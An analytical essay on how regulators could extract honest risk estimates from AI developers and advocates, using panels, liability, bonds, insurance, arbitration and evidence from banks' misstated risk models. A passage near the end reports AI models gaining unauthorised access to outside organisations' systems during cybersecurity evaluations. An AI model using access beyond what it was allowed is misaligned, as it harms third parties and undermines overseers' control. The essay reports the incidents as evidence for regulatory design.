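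One defence is to take the two unscored numbers from a neutral panel and ask the developer only for the chance of an incident. If the panel chooses 0.016 and 0.001, even a developer that states a zero chance can't bring the prior below 0.001. After the bad result, the product would still be about 10, so the regulator would restrict the system. Falsely stating zero would also be risky, because if the true chance of an incident is 20%, a developer that states zero on ten independent questions of this kind has only an 11% chance of seeing no incidents.

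The drawback is that the regulator no longer uses what the developer knows about its own system, except through the proxy and any evidence the developer gives the panel. The regulator could still ask the developer for all three numbers and publish them in advance. If an incident then occurred, the developer couldn't dismiss it as irrelevant without contradicting its earlier statement.

Another defence is to conceal from forecasters which decision their answers will affect. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI system breaks a large question into smaller ones and is told that the forecasters who answer them won't know the original. A neutral panelist who doesn't know what decision is at stake has less opportunity to slant an answer towards it. This would rarely work on a developer, which could easily guess why a regulator was asking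 about incidents with its products.

### AI forecasters

AI forecasters could answer far more proxy questions than a human panel. *Foresight Arena* (2026) scores AI agents on prediction markets using proper scoring rules, and records their forecasts on a blockchain before the outcomes are known so they can't be changed later. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the model is told in its instructions that its reward will depend on the Brier score. Neither setup shows how a model would answer if its forecast could determine whether its own developer may release a product.

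Simulations can be used to score forecasts that a restriction would normally make impossible to check. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) copies a saved game of a simulated world, changes something, lets the altered world run and scores forecasts of what happens. A regulator could use the same approach to see the simulated results of both permitting and restricting an AI system. The simulations could also generate enough rare disasters to show whether a forecaster can tell a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.01. But a forecaster that does well in a simulated world may still be wrong about a real AI system, especially if the simulation leaves out whatever makes that system dangerous.

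The regulator would also have to check who built the forecasting model, because one from the company under review may favour that company's products. An easy test for this bias is to give the model the same evidence twice, changing only the developer's name, and see whether its forecast changes. Chan also notes that it is unclear how anyone could impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

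## Bonds, insurance and final offers as checks on exaggeration

A developer that would readily state a prior of 0.0001 might hesitate to accept liability for the damage its system could do. A regulator can therefore offer the developer a choice that could cost it money and infer from its decision a limit on the prior it actually holds.

### What accepting liability reveals

Suppose the regulator permits a system only if the developer agrees to pay M dollars should the system cause a catastrophe. A developer that puts the chance of paying at p gives up p × M on average. If permission is worth G to the developer, it accepts only when

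p × M < G, or p < G/M

If permission is worth $1 billion, as in the earlier examples, a developer facing a $1 trillion liability will accept it only if it puts the probability of danger below 0.001, which is also the regulator's cut-off after testing. After one clean result, the second developer's prior of 0.004 falls to 0.0004, so it expects to pay $400 million and accepts. After a bad result, its probability would rise to about 0.039. Under the rule that relied on stated priors, it could still get its system released by stating a prior of 0.0001. With the liability, release would cost it an expected $39 billion, so it would give up, whatever it said in public.

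The regulator still has to estimate what permission is worth, but a modest error does little harm. If the true value is $1.2 billion, the developer's limit rises only to 0.0012. With an accuracy payment, the same error left the developer $200 million to gain by lying.

The limit applies to the chance of paying, which may be much smaller than the chance that the system is dangerous. If victims would win in court over only one dangerous system in five, the developer accepts at any probability of danger up to 0.005. Changes in the law can narrow this gap. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft legislation that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages.

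Liability also does not correct sincere overconfidence. When several developers could release similar systems, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to do so. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives this "winner's curse" as one reason to involve insurers, who would make their own estimates.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's wealth

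Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that because people can't lose more than they own, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility itself can lose at most $100 million.

The next table applies this to a developer that faces a liability of $1 trillion and values permission at $1 billion. It assumes that the owners keep the $1 billion even if the developer goes bankrupt.

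| Developer's wealth | Accepts if its probability after the test is below | Equivalent held prior after one clean result |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.001 | 0.0099 |
| $100 billion | 0.01 | 0.092 |
| $10 billion | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| $1 billion | 1 | any |

A developer worth $100 billion would go ahead even if it were almost as worried as the second advocate, and raising the liability to $10 trillion would not change that. A start-up would accept any liability, so its acceptance is not evidence of how worried it is.

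Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Firms then have more reason to be careful, because proper care removes their liability altogether instead of only making an accident less likely. But under this rule the regulator learns less about a developer's prior from its acceptance of liability, because a developer that expects to meet the standard of care can accept liability however dangerous it thinks the system is. To learn about priors, the regulator needs *strict liability*, under which the developer pays regardless of how careful it was.

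### Posting the money in advance

An *assurance bond* is money that a firm deposits before starting a risky activity and gets back if no harm follows. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed setting the bond at the best current estimate of the largest damage the activity could do. The money would earn interest in escrow, and the firm would recover it only by proving that the damage had not happened or would not happen.

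This ensures that the money can be collected, but only up to the amount the firm can raise. A developer that posts $10 billion for permission worth $1 billion shows only that it thinks the chance of losing the bond is below 0.1.

Tying up money also has a cost. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, define this cost as the difference between the interest on the bond and what the firm could have earned elsewhere, and expect it to be minimal on average. But if the difference is three percentage points a year, a $10 billion bond costs $600 million over two years, and the developer posts it only if the chance of losing it is below 0.04. Over five years the cost is $1.5 billion, so even a developer certain of its system's safety would refuse. So the regulator can't treat a refusal as a sign of a high prior.

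Instead of tying up its own money, a firm can pay a surety company to guarantee the bond. Costanza and Cornwell give the usual fee as 1% to 5% of the bond. Since the surety has to cover its expected losses, the fee sets an upper limit on the surety's estimate of the risk. But a 1% fee shows only that this estimate is below 0.01, and 0.01 is ten times the regulator's cut-off.

Costanza and Cornwell would have a quasi-judicial body decide how much of the bond to refund and when, using the latest independent science, with the burden of proof on the firm. They expect this to give firms a strong incentive to fund research that reduces the uncertainty. For an AI developer, that might mean paying for better tests. But the developer would again have reason to exaggerate its system's safety at the refund hearing, as it had when stating its prior.

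### Relying on an insurer's estimate

Compulsory insurance makes the developer's application depend on the insurer's probability instead of its own. If the developer has to insure the full $1 trillion and the insurer charges exactly its expected loss, the premium is below $1 billion only when the insurer's probability is below 0.001. The developer can still argue for a lower probability, but the insurer loses money if it accepts one that is too low.

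Few developers would buy this cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover pays for losses that the person with $30,000 would never have borne. For a developer worth $100 billion, nine-tenths of the premium for $1 trillion of cover would pay for such losses.

Compulsory insurance can make a firm less careful, however. Shavell describes a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't see how well the utility trains its workers, better training doesn't lower the premium, and the utility no longer has its own $200 million at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe care and to weaken them when they can't. An AI insurer could check whether a developer ran a test, but it would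 find it harder to tell whether the developer trained the system to pass that test.

Insurers have limited wealth too. One with $50 billion that insures against a $1 trillion loss can lose only $50 billion, so it can afford to charge too little.

### Cover for AI so far

Specialty insurers and start-ups are moving into AI insurance as some large insurers exclude AI risks, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found the same trend in July. Existing policies may still cover many AI harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected them to cover most or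 all of the harms seen by then. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to strengthen the market.

Catastrophes may be harder to insure. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic says that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was hundreds of times smaller than the liability in the example.

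The prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus, so companies have reason to include even remote ones. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such a catastrophe is.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up collateral and receive a yearly payment, but lose some or all of the collateral if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for AI. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, for a yearly payment of 10% to 14% of the collateral. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million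 to $500 million of cover, at most a two-thousandth of $1 trillion.

The price would be a poor guide to the investors' probability. A payment of 12% could mean that they expect to lose 2% and want five times that on top, or that they expect to lose 4% and want twice that on top. AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But it also notes that a payout would probably coincide with a fall in AI shares, which is reason enough for some investors to stay away.

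The extra charge also affects who gets permission. At the proposed prices, developers pay five to seven times the expected loss. At those prices, $1 trillion of cover would cost less than $1 billion only if investors put the probability below about 0.0002. The second developer's system, at 0.0004 after its clean test, would stay off the market even if investors agreed with that figure.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggest a *mutual*, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Each member would gain from a low risk estimate for its own system but would have to help pay for a rival's disaster. A mutual might therefore reveal how dangerous developers think one another's systems are, unless they all agree to rate each other's systems leniently.

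The incentive audit applies to these proposals too, since anyone who sells AI insurance gains if it becomes compulsory. Trout is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but he states in his 2026 article that he finished the research for it before joining and that the company didn't fund it.

### Who sets the insured sum

People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe usually disagree about its size as well. The developer's choice depends only on the product p × M, so an advocate can achieve as much by getting the insured sum raised tenfold as by getting an insurer to raise its probability tenfold. A developer can likewise gain as much by arguing the sum down as by arguing the probability down.

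Costanza and Perrings would set the bond at the best estimate of the largest possible damage, which doesn't settle this argument. Costanza and Cornwell suggest that the existing regulator or a new independent agency could run the scheme. They answer the complaint that only large firms could afford the bonds by saying that a firm that can't cover its possible damage shouldn't pass the cost to the public. Shavell objects to requiring firms to own enough to cover the worst case. A chemical plant might cause losses of $2 million but have expected losses of only $100,000, and a minimum asset rule would shut out an owner who could easily pay the $100,000.

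American nuclear law avoids estimating the worst case. As the blogger aashishreddy describes it, plant operators had to buy as much private insurance as was available, and after a major accident every operator would owe a further premium. This gave operators a reason to watch one another and helped lead them to set up an industry body for this. Trout's 2024 paper uses the same precedent to propose strict but limited liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance. Limiting liability makes the risk insurable, but it also makes a developer's acceptance of that liability weaker evidence of its prior.

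A regulator that mainly wants to learn about priors can set the sum without knowing the worst case. It divides the value of permission by its cut-off, which gives $1 billion/0.001, or $1 trillion. The cut-off already reflects the cost ratio, so any argument about costs happens once, before anyone applies. Compensating victims may require a different sum.

### Inferring a prior from the decision to pay for a trial

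A developer also reveals something about its beliefs when it pays for tests that might fail. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies a drug company that can pay C to run a trial and earns R if the regulator approves the drug. The regulator chooses τ, the largest chance that an ineffective drug passes. The regulator doesn't know the company's prior and doesn't ask for it.

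The company runs the trial only if it expects at least to break even, so it must put its chance of approval at C/R or higher. The chance that the drug is ineffective and still passes is at most τ. Dividing the second number by the first gives

probability that an approved drug is ineffective ≤ τ × R/C

This probability uses the company's own prior. If that prior had made the drug look worse than this, the company would not have paid for the trial.

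Bates and colleagues apply the formula to US drug approval, with a trial cost of $50 million. Two successful trials correspond to a τ of 0.0625%. For a drug worth $1 billion, at most 1.25% of approvals should be false, and for one worth $10 billion, at most 12.5%. For a drug worth $100 billion, the formula gives no limit, because a company would expect a profit of about $13 million from testing a drug it knew to be useless. Bates and colleagues recommend setting τ at about C/4R, which would keep false approvals below 25% and subject more profitable drugs to stricter tests.

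In the AI version, a dangerous system replaces the ineffective drug. Nine in 100 dangerous systems pass the test in the running example, so τ is 0.09. If testing costs $100 million and permission is worth $1 billion, the formula only limits the probability of danger to 0.9. Making the tests more expensive can't bring the limit below 0.09, because nobody would spend more than $1 billion to win $1 billion. Requiring four independent clean tests, still costing $100 million in total, would reduce τ to about 0.00007 and the limit to about 0.0007. That is below the regulator's cut-off, so the regulator could permit the system without asking anyone for a prior.

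Almost all of this reassurance comes from the strictness of the tests. A safe system passes all four about 66% of the time, so a developer that spends $100 million for a chance at $1 billion shows only that it puts the probability of danger below 0.85. Even the second advocate's prior is far below that. A drug company's decision to pay for a final-stage trial is much more informative, because companies abandon an estimated 30,000 candidates for every one that reaches that stage.

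A second theorem by Bates and colleagues shows that false approvals stay within a similar limit even if companies have mistaken priors, or none at all, as long as the companies don't lose money as a group. Bates and colleagues find this reassuring about drug companies, because those companies stay in business. AI developers can't offer the same reassurance yet. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. Such a company may be paying for tests with investors' money, in the hope of profits that don't depend on any single release.

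### Making a judge choose one side's number

In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits a number, and a neutral judge must adopt one of the two unchanged. She picks the one closer to her own view. An extreme number is therefore likely to lose, whereas if the judge averaged the numbers, each side would gain by exaggerating as much as it could.

Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out how far each side will still go. A more extreme offer gains more if the judge adopts it, but she adopts it less often. Let a be the advocate's offer and d the developer's, both measured as logarithms of the odds to base 10, so that one unit is a factor of ten. If P is the chance that the judge's view lies above the midpoint between the offers, then

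expected result = d + (a − d) × P

Raising a by a small step adds P times the step to the expected result. But it also moves the midpoint up by half a step, which lowers P by half the step times f, the density of the judge's likely view at the midpoint. At the advocate's best offer the two effects cancel:

P = (a − d) × f/2

The same reasoning for the developer gives 1 − P = (a − d) × f/2. So P is one half, and the gap between the offers is 1/f. Trainor, in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, gives the result when the judge's view follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

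a − d = σ × √(2π) ≈ 2.5σ

Each offer is therefore about 1.25 standard deviations from the judge's mean. If σ is half a power of ten, the two offers are 1.25 powers of ten apart, a factor of about 18 in odds. If the judge's mean is the academic's 0.006, the developer offers about 0.0014 and the advocate about 0.025.

An 18-fold gap is much smaller than the 111-fold gap between the most distant priors actually held in the running example. But the offers depend only on what the parties expect from the judge. A developer that holds 0.001 and one that holds 0.004 would both offer 0.0014, so the regulator can't tell from the offer which one it is facing.

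The calculation assumes that the two sides want opposite things, care only about the average result on the log-odds scale and know how the judge's view is distributed. *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* shows that under similar assumptions, and for most common distributions, the offers end up two or more standard deviations apart, so the method may fail at its original purpose of bringing the two sides together. Farber finds that the more risk-averse side makes a more moderate offer, which the judge is then more likely to choose. He also finds that the offers move apart as the judge becomes harder to predict. If σ were a full power of ten, the offers would differ by a factor of about 320.

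The outcome changes when the parties care only whether the regulator permits the system. After one clean result, the developer needs the judge to adopt any number below the critical prior of 0.0099. Its best offer is just below 0.0099, since a lower one is less likely to win and gains nothing more. The advocate offers a number just above 0.0099. The judge then picks the offer on the same side of 0.0099 as her own view, so the decision is the same as if the regulator had asked her directly. With a mean of 0.006 and σ at half a power of ten, she favours restriction about 33% of the time. If the parties had made the 18-fold offers, the chance of restriction would have been 50%.

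A judge may also learn from the offers. Gibbons (1988), in *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, studies arbitrators who use the offers to infer something that only the parties know. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014) also let the parties spend money to boost their claims before an uninformed arbitrator, who allows for their incentive to distort. In both models, an offer can change what the judge believes as well as being one of the options she chooses between, so the simple equilibrium no longer applies.

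Research on real disputes weakens the case for final offers. People adopted the method because they believed that an arbitrator who can choose any number will split the difference, which rewards exaggeration. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that arbitrators give less weight to the offers and more to the facts when the offers are far apart. Parties can still influence the award by exaggerating, but less than they could if arbitrators split the difference. In another paper, they used existing estimates of arbitrators' behaviour to calculate the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to a ruling. The range was wider when the arbitrator could choose any number, so final offers seem to leave less room for agreement.

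This research concerns labour disputes, where arbitrators can look up what similar workers earn. A judge of AI danger has no comparable figures to look up, so she may rely more on the offers she receives.

### What an advocate could stake

Asking an advocate to match a developer's bond would silence most campaign groups. A group with a budget of $5 million can't guarantee the $10 billion that society loses in the earlier examples when the regulator wrongly restricts a safe system. Shavell's objection to minimum assets applies even more strongly here, because the group may know something important and has no revenue from the release.

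It would also be unfair to take an advocate's deposit whenever a system proves safe. After one clean result, the second advocate puts the probability of danger at 0.011. She thinks the system is almost 99% likely to be safe, but still has good reason to want it restricted. A fair stake would have to offer winnings large enough to make up for the likely loss. At odds of 999 to 1, an advocate who stakes $1,000 wins $999,000 if the system proves dangerous, and breaks even on average if the probability of danger is exactly 0.001. The second advocate would expect to gain about $10,000, so she could afford to back her view.

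A small bet won't stop an advocate who cares strongly about the decision. The advocate in the earlier example, whose prior was 0.0005 and who would give up $1 million for a restriction, expects to lose half of her stake, so it would have to exceed $2 million to deter her. Whoever took the other side would then owe about $2 billion after a catastrophe. The bet would also have to be on a proxy question, because a restriction would prevent anyone from observing what would have happened without it.

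The regulator could ration objections instead of requiring money. If it reviews 20 systems a year and lets each group force extra testing on three of them, a group that uses an objection on one system can't use it on another. This burdens a poor group no more than a rich one. The regulator would learn which systems each group fears most, but not how high the group's priors are. A group could also get six objections instead of three by splitting in two.

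## Detecting misstated risks: the evidence from banks and what carries over to AI

A regulator that can't make developers stake enough money on their risk estimates can still look for signs that the estimates are false. Bank supervisors have long done this, because large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital requirement

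A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. Losses reduce it before they reach depositors, so regulators set a minimum. Banks generally want to hold less, because they regard capital as more expensive than borrowing.

The Basel rules, a set of international standards, tie this minimum to the riskiness of a bank's assets. Under the first version, from 1988, an ordinary company loan counted in full whoever the borrower was, and a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its weighted total, so a $100 million loan required $8 million. Basel II, published in 2004, let a bank with approved models estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula turns that probability into a weight, so a lower estimate means the bank needs less capital.

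Under the Basel II formula, required capital changes fastest when the probability of default is small. At the median estimate in one German dataset, 0.38%, reporting a probability 22% to 29% lower reduces required capital by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. Even a small understatement reduces the capital a bank must hold, whereas under a permit-or-restrict rule a false number benefits whoever reports it only if it changes the decision.

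A similar rule applies to trading. A bank reports its *value at risk*, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, and must hold capital of at least three times the same measure calculated over ten days.

### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Loans default often enough for researchers to check banks' risk estimates against what happened. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans. German banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, a bank's own estimates therefore determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

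Borrowers defaulted more often than the banks had predicted when those predictions affected how much capital the banks had to hold. Using the actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The same banks' estimates showed no such bias when they had no effect on required capital. This pattern held every year until the data ended in 2012, through a downturn and a recovery.

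Banks that later failed provide a stricter test of whether reported risks are accurate. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries. Reported risk rose before a failure only at banks that had not adopted internal models, and it fell at weakly capitalised banks that had.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted the days on which large American, European and Canadian banks lost more than their stated value at risk. Banks that report their risk honestly and accurately should average 0.63 of these "exceptions" per quarter. The banks in the study averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 after that, so they overstated their trading risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. A supervisor who looked only at the average for 2002 to 2013, which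 was 0.54, would have found nothing wrong.

Because the crisis surprised everyone, Begley and colleagues looked for understated risk where banks had the most to gain from it. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They also compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. Regulators put a bank in a "green" zone if it has had at most four exceptions in the past year and in a "yellow" zone if it has had five to nine. A green bank has good reason to avoid the compliance costs of the yellow zone, while a bank that has just crossed the threshold already bears many of them. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. The quality of their models is unlikely to have changed so sharply at the threshold.

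Even daily trading results are weak evidence about a single bank. The next table assumes 250 independent trading days a year and normally distributed profits and losses.

| Understatement of value at risk | Chance of an exception each day | Expected exceptions in a year | Chance of staying in the green zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 12% | 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 19% | 3% | 7.5 | 13% |

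In a given year, an honest bank has about a one in nine chance of leaving the green zone, while a bank that understates its risk by 12% has a slightly more than even chance of leaving it.

### Comparing estimates of the same risk

Researchers can check for misstated risks without waiting for defaults by comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved the loan to the new rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default in the coming year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

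*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares banks' estimates of default probability for loans they made jointly. US regulators collect these estimates, and the data covered fifteen banks and 14,870 loan facilities from 2010 to 2013. Plosser and Santos used the median estimate for each loan as a benchmark. Some banks were consistently above it and others consistently below, and those below tended to have less capital. The gap between a low-capital bank and a high-capital one could reach a percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk weight by about a third. This gap was concentrated in loans to private companies, which outsiders find harder to assess.

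This method reveals only differences between banks. If every bank believes a borrower has a 1% chance of default and every bank reports 0.5%, the median is 0.5% and no bank looks suspicious. Plosser and Santos warn that banks that know supervisors will compare them may report what they expect other banks to report. Forecasters whose pay depends on predicting each other's forecasts have the same incentive.

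### Comparing estimates with conduct

A bank that privately considers a borrower risky will usually charge more interest. In the German data, interest rates were higher on the loans where the banks' estimates determined capital requirements, although the stated default probabilities were lower. The rates also predicted defaults better than the official estimates did. Interest rates are informative because a bank that priced its loans to match an understated risk would lose money on them.

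In a related check, Plosser and Santos looked at the banks that lead joint loans and largely set the interest rate. Low-capital banks' official estimates explained less of the variation in those rates than other banks' estimates did. The low-capital banks apparently set rates using information that they left out of their reports to the regulator.

A bank's conduct can also show whether its risk reports reflect facts it must have noticed. A bank's reported value at risk should rise after markets become more volatile, but Begley and colleagues found that it rose less when the bank was short of capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that weakly capitalised banks raised their dividends more than other banks did after supervisors approved their models. Those dividends used money that could have absorbed losses.

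### How much of the bias is deliberate

Not every study finds widespread understatement. Firestone and Rezende also compared banks' estimates for jointly made loans and found wide disagreement, but few banks set default probabilities systematically low. Large differences between banks therefore don't by themselves show that banks understate risk in ways that save capital.

When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimated default probability didn't change significantly, so the German banks don't seem to have simply rewritten their numbers either. The bias was greater in new loans. By 2010, the estimates understated default risk by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think the reform made the banks' models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives. A loan officer who stops recording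 bad news about a borrower can produce that result without anyone deciding to lie, so the tests detect bias more reliably than dishonesty.

Banks' incentive to save capital has also been used to explain opposite patterns. Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for the safest borrowers. They explained that the capital formula is steepest there, so a small reduction in reported risk saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found a larger bias for riskier borrowers. They explained that the formula is flatter there, so a bank needs a bigger reduction to save the same amount. The two findings may be compatible, since the studies use different banks and benchmarks. But either pattern is weaker evidence for an explanation that fits both than for one that predicted only that pattern.

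The link with capital is harder to dismiss, because Plosser and Santos still found it when they compared each bank with itself at different times. Low-capital banks being less cautious in general wouldn't explain that. However, their sample includes some banks in a trial period, whose estimates didn't yet determine their capital requirements. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that approval of internal models lowered reported risk enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points. They attribute part of this to manipulation, because the fall in reported risk was larger where banks had little capital and where the legal framework for supervision was weak.

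### Penalties, floors and limits on models

Regulators penalise banks that exceed their stated value at risk too often. The multiplier that turns value at risk into a capital requirement starts at 3.0 and rises to 4.0 for a bank with ten or more exceptions in a year. But a bank that understates its risk by a quarter faces a maximum requirement of

0.75 × 4.0 = 3.0

times its true value at risk, which is exactly what an honest bank pays. Apart from compliance costs and closer scrutiny, it can never end up with a higher requirement than if it had told the truth, and it saves capital until the exceptions accumulate. Begley and colleagues add that the delay is worth most to a bank in trouble, because raising capital later may be cheaper than raising it in a crisis.

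A floor limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate. The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, which complete the post-crisis Basel III standards, stop a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. They also set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans. The European Union introduced the overall floor at 50% in 2025 and is raising it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. British rules are due to take effect in January 2027.

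For loans to large companies and to other banks, the same reforms still let a bank estimate the probability of default but require it to use standard figures for how much it would lose. The German evidence supports this restriction, since the gap between capital requirements and actual losses was much greater when banks estimated the size of the loss as well as the probability of default.

The economist Jean-Edouard Colliard argues that floors can increase total risk in the banking system. Banks that hit the floor need more capital for each loan, so they lend less. Interest rates then rise, which makes lending more profitable for banks above the floor and gives them a stronger reason to adopt optimistic models. Colliard prefers to penalise banks whose loans turn out worse than they predicted, which works only if the penalties are large enough and are imposed while the bank can still pay.

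Complicated rules can also favour firms that can afford to comply. Only the largest German banks adopted internal models, and they expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the others. An AI rule that reduces the regulatory burden on developers who produce an elaborate risk model could help the largest developers in the same way.

### What carries over to AI

Banks misstate default probabilities by amounts that would be hard to notice in a dispute about AI. An understatement of 25% stands out when honest banks should roughly agree about a borrower, but the honest parties in the running example differ a hundredfold. A floor at 72.5% of a neutral panel's estimate would therefore override honest priors as well as restrain exaggeration. If the panel's estimate were 0.006, the floor would be 0.00435, and both developers would have to raise their honest priors, 0.001 and 0.004, to meet it.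 The regulator would in effect be using the panel's estimate instead of theirs.

A much lower floor might still be useful. With a floor of 0.001, the second developer could not get its system released after the bad test result by stating a prior of 0.0001. But the floor would also block a developer with an honest and well-supported prior of 0.00005, whose system the rule would otherwise permit. Colliard's objection has a parallel here too, because if the floor keeps some developers' systems off the market, permission becomes more valuable to their rivals.

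Bank regulators also know that the error to worry about is understated risk. Under the Basel rules, no opposing party reports high default probabilities, so a floor or a penalty for low estimates doesn't add to anyone else's exaggeration. With AI, raising every estimate by a fixed proportion to correct for developers would push the advocates' estimates even higher. The regulator needs to test each party separately for both overstatement and understatement.

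**Outcomes.** Suppose every released system has passed one clean test like the one in the running example, and a developer that holds a prior of 0.004 always states 0.0004. After the test, the developer really believes each system has about a 0.0004 chance of being dangerous. If it is right, the regulator will wait an average of about 2,500 releases for the first dangerous system to give it a reason to doubt the stated number.

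An advocate's overstatement should be detectable sooner, because every uneventful release counts against it. If an advocate always states a probability of 0.10 but believes it is 0.03, about 290 releases without a dangerous system would shift the odds tenfold towards the lower number. That is still far too many releases to wait for, and a system that has caused no harm so far may yet be dangerous.

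Less serious incidents can be counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A proxy question for both developers and advocates could be how many such incidents will occur in the next six months.

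Even if a developer hides nothing, the number of incidents it reports depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. Staff discovered the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, when they found some that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weaker evidence about the models' general behaviour than four unrelated incidents would be.

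AI developers don't own systems jointly in the way that banks share loans, but a regulator could still ask them to assess the same systems. British supervisors once gave several banks a common portfolio to assess, and the banks' models implied a wide range of capital requirements. The AI regulator could give developers, advocates and a neutral panel the same anonymous files of test results and ask each for a prior. If the files covered some of a developer's own past systems, the regulator could see whether the developer rated them less dangerous than others did, much as researchers compared ski judges' scores for skiers from their own country with other judges' scores. The developer would probably recognise its own systems, though, and its lower numbers might reflect real knowledge of them.

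METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with the reverse arrangement, in which one assessor examined several companies. METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. If each company had stated its own probability for that risk beforehand, METR could have compared how far each departed from a common standard.

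A regulator would learn more from the German design, because it separates the effect of incentives from the effect of knowledge. The regulator could collect priors for every system but at first let them count for only a randomly chosen half. If honest priors for comparable systems vary by about half a power of ten, then with 20 systems in each half, a tenfold understatement where the priors count would be more than six times the standard error and easy to detect. A 25% understatement like the German banks' would be less than one standard error, and raising it to two would take about 128 systems in each half. The same comparison would show whether advocates state higher priors when they count. Parties that expected the comparison could exaggerate in both halves, although they would gain nothing directly in the half that doesn't count.

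**Conduct.** What a developer spends on safety can set a lower limit on the probability of danger it believes in. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion would lose everything in a catastrophe, and pays $100 million for a safeguard that it expects to halve the chance of one. If it bought the safeguard for that reason alone, its probability p before adding it must satisfy

p × ½ × $100 billion ≥ $100 million

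so p is at least 0.002. A developer that told the regulator 0.0004 would have some explaining to do.

Developers take costly precautions. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive cites the company's strict biological safeguards and the delay of its Mythos model as commercially costly choices. Conduct is harder to interpret here than in banking. A higher interest rate compensates a bank for risk without making the loan safer, while a safeguard reduces the risk that it suggests the developer sees. Companies also adopt safeguards to prevent ordinary misuse and reassure customers. Having few safeguards may mean that a developer sees little danger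 or that it is careless.

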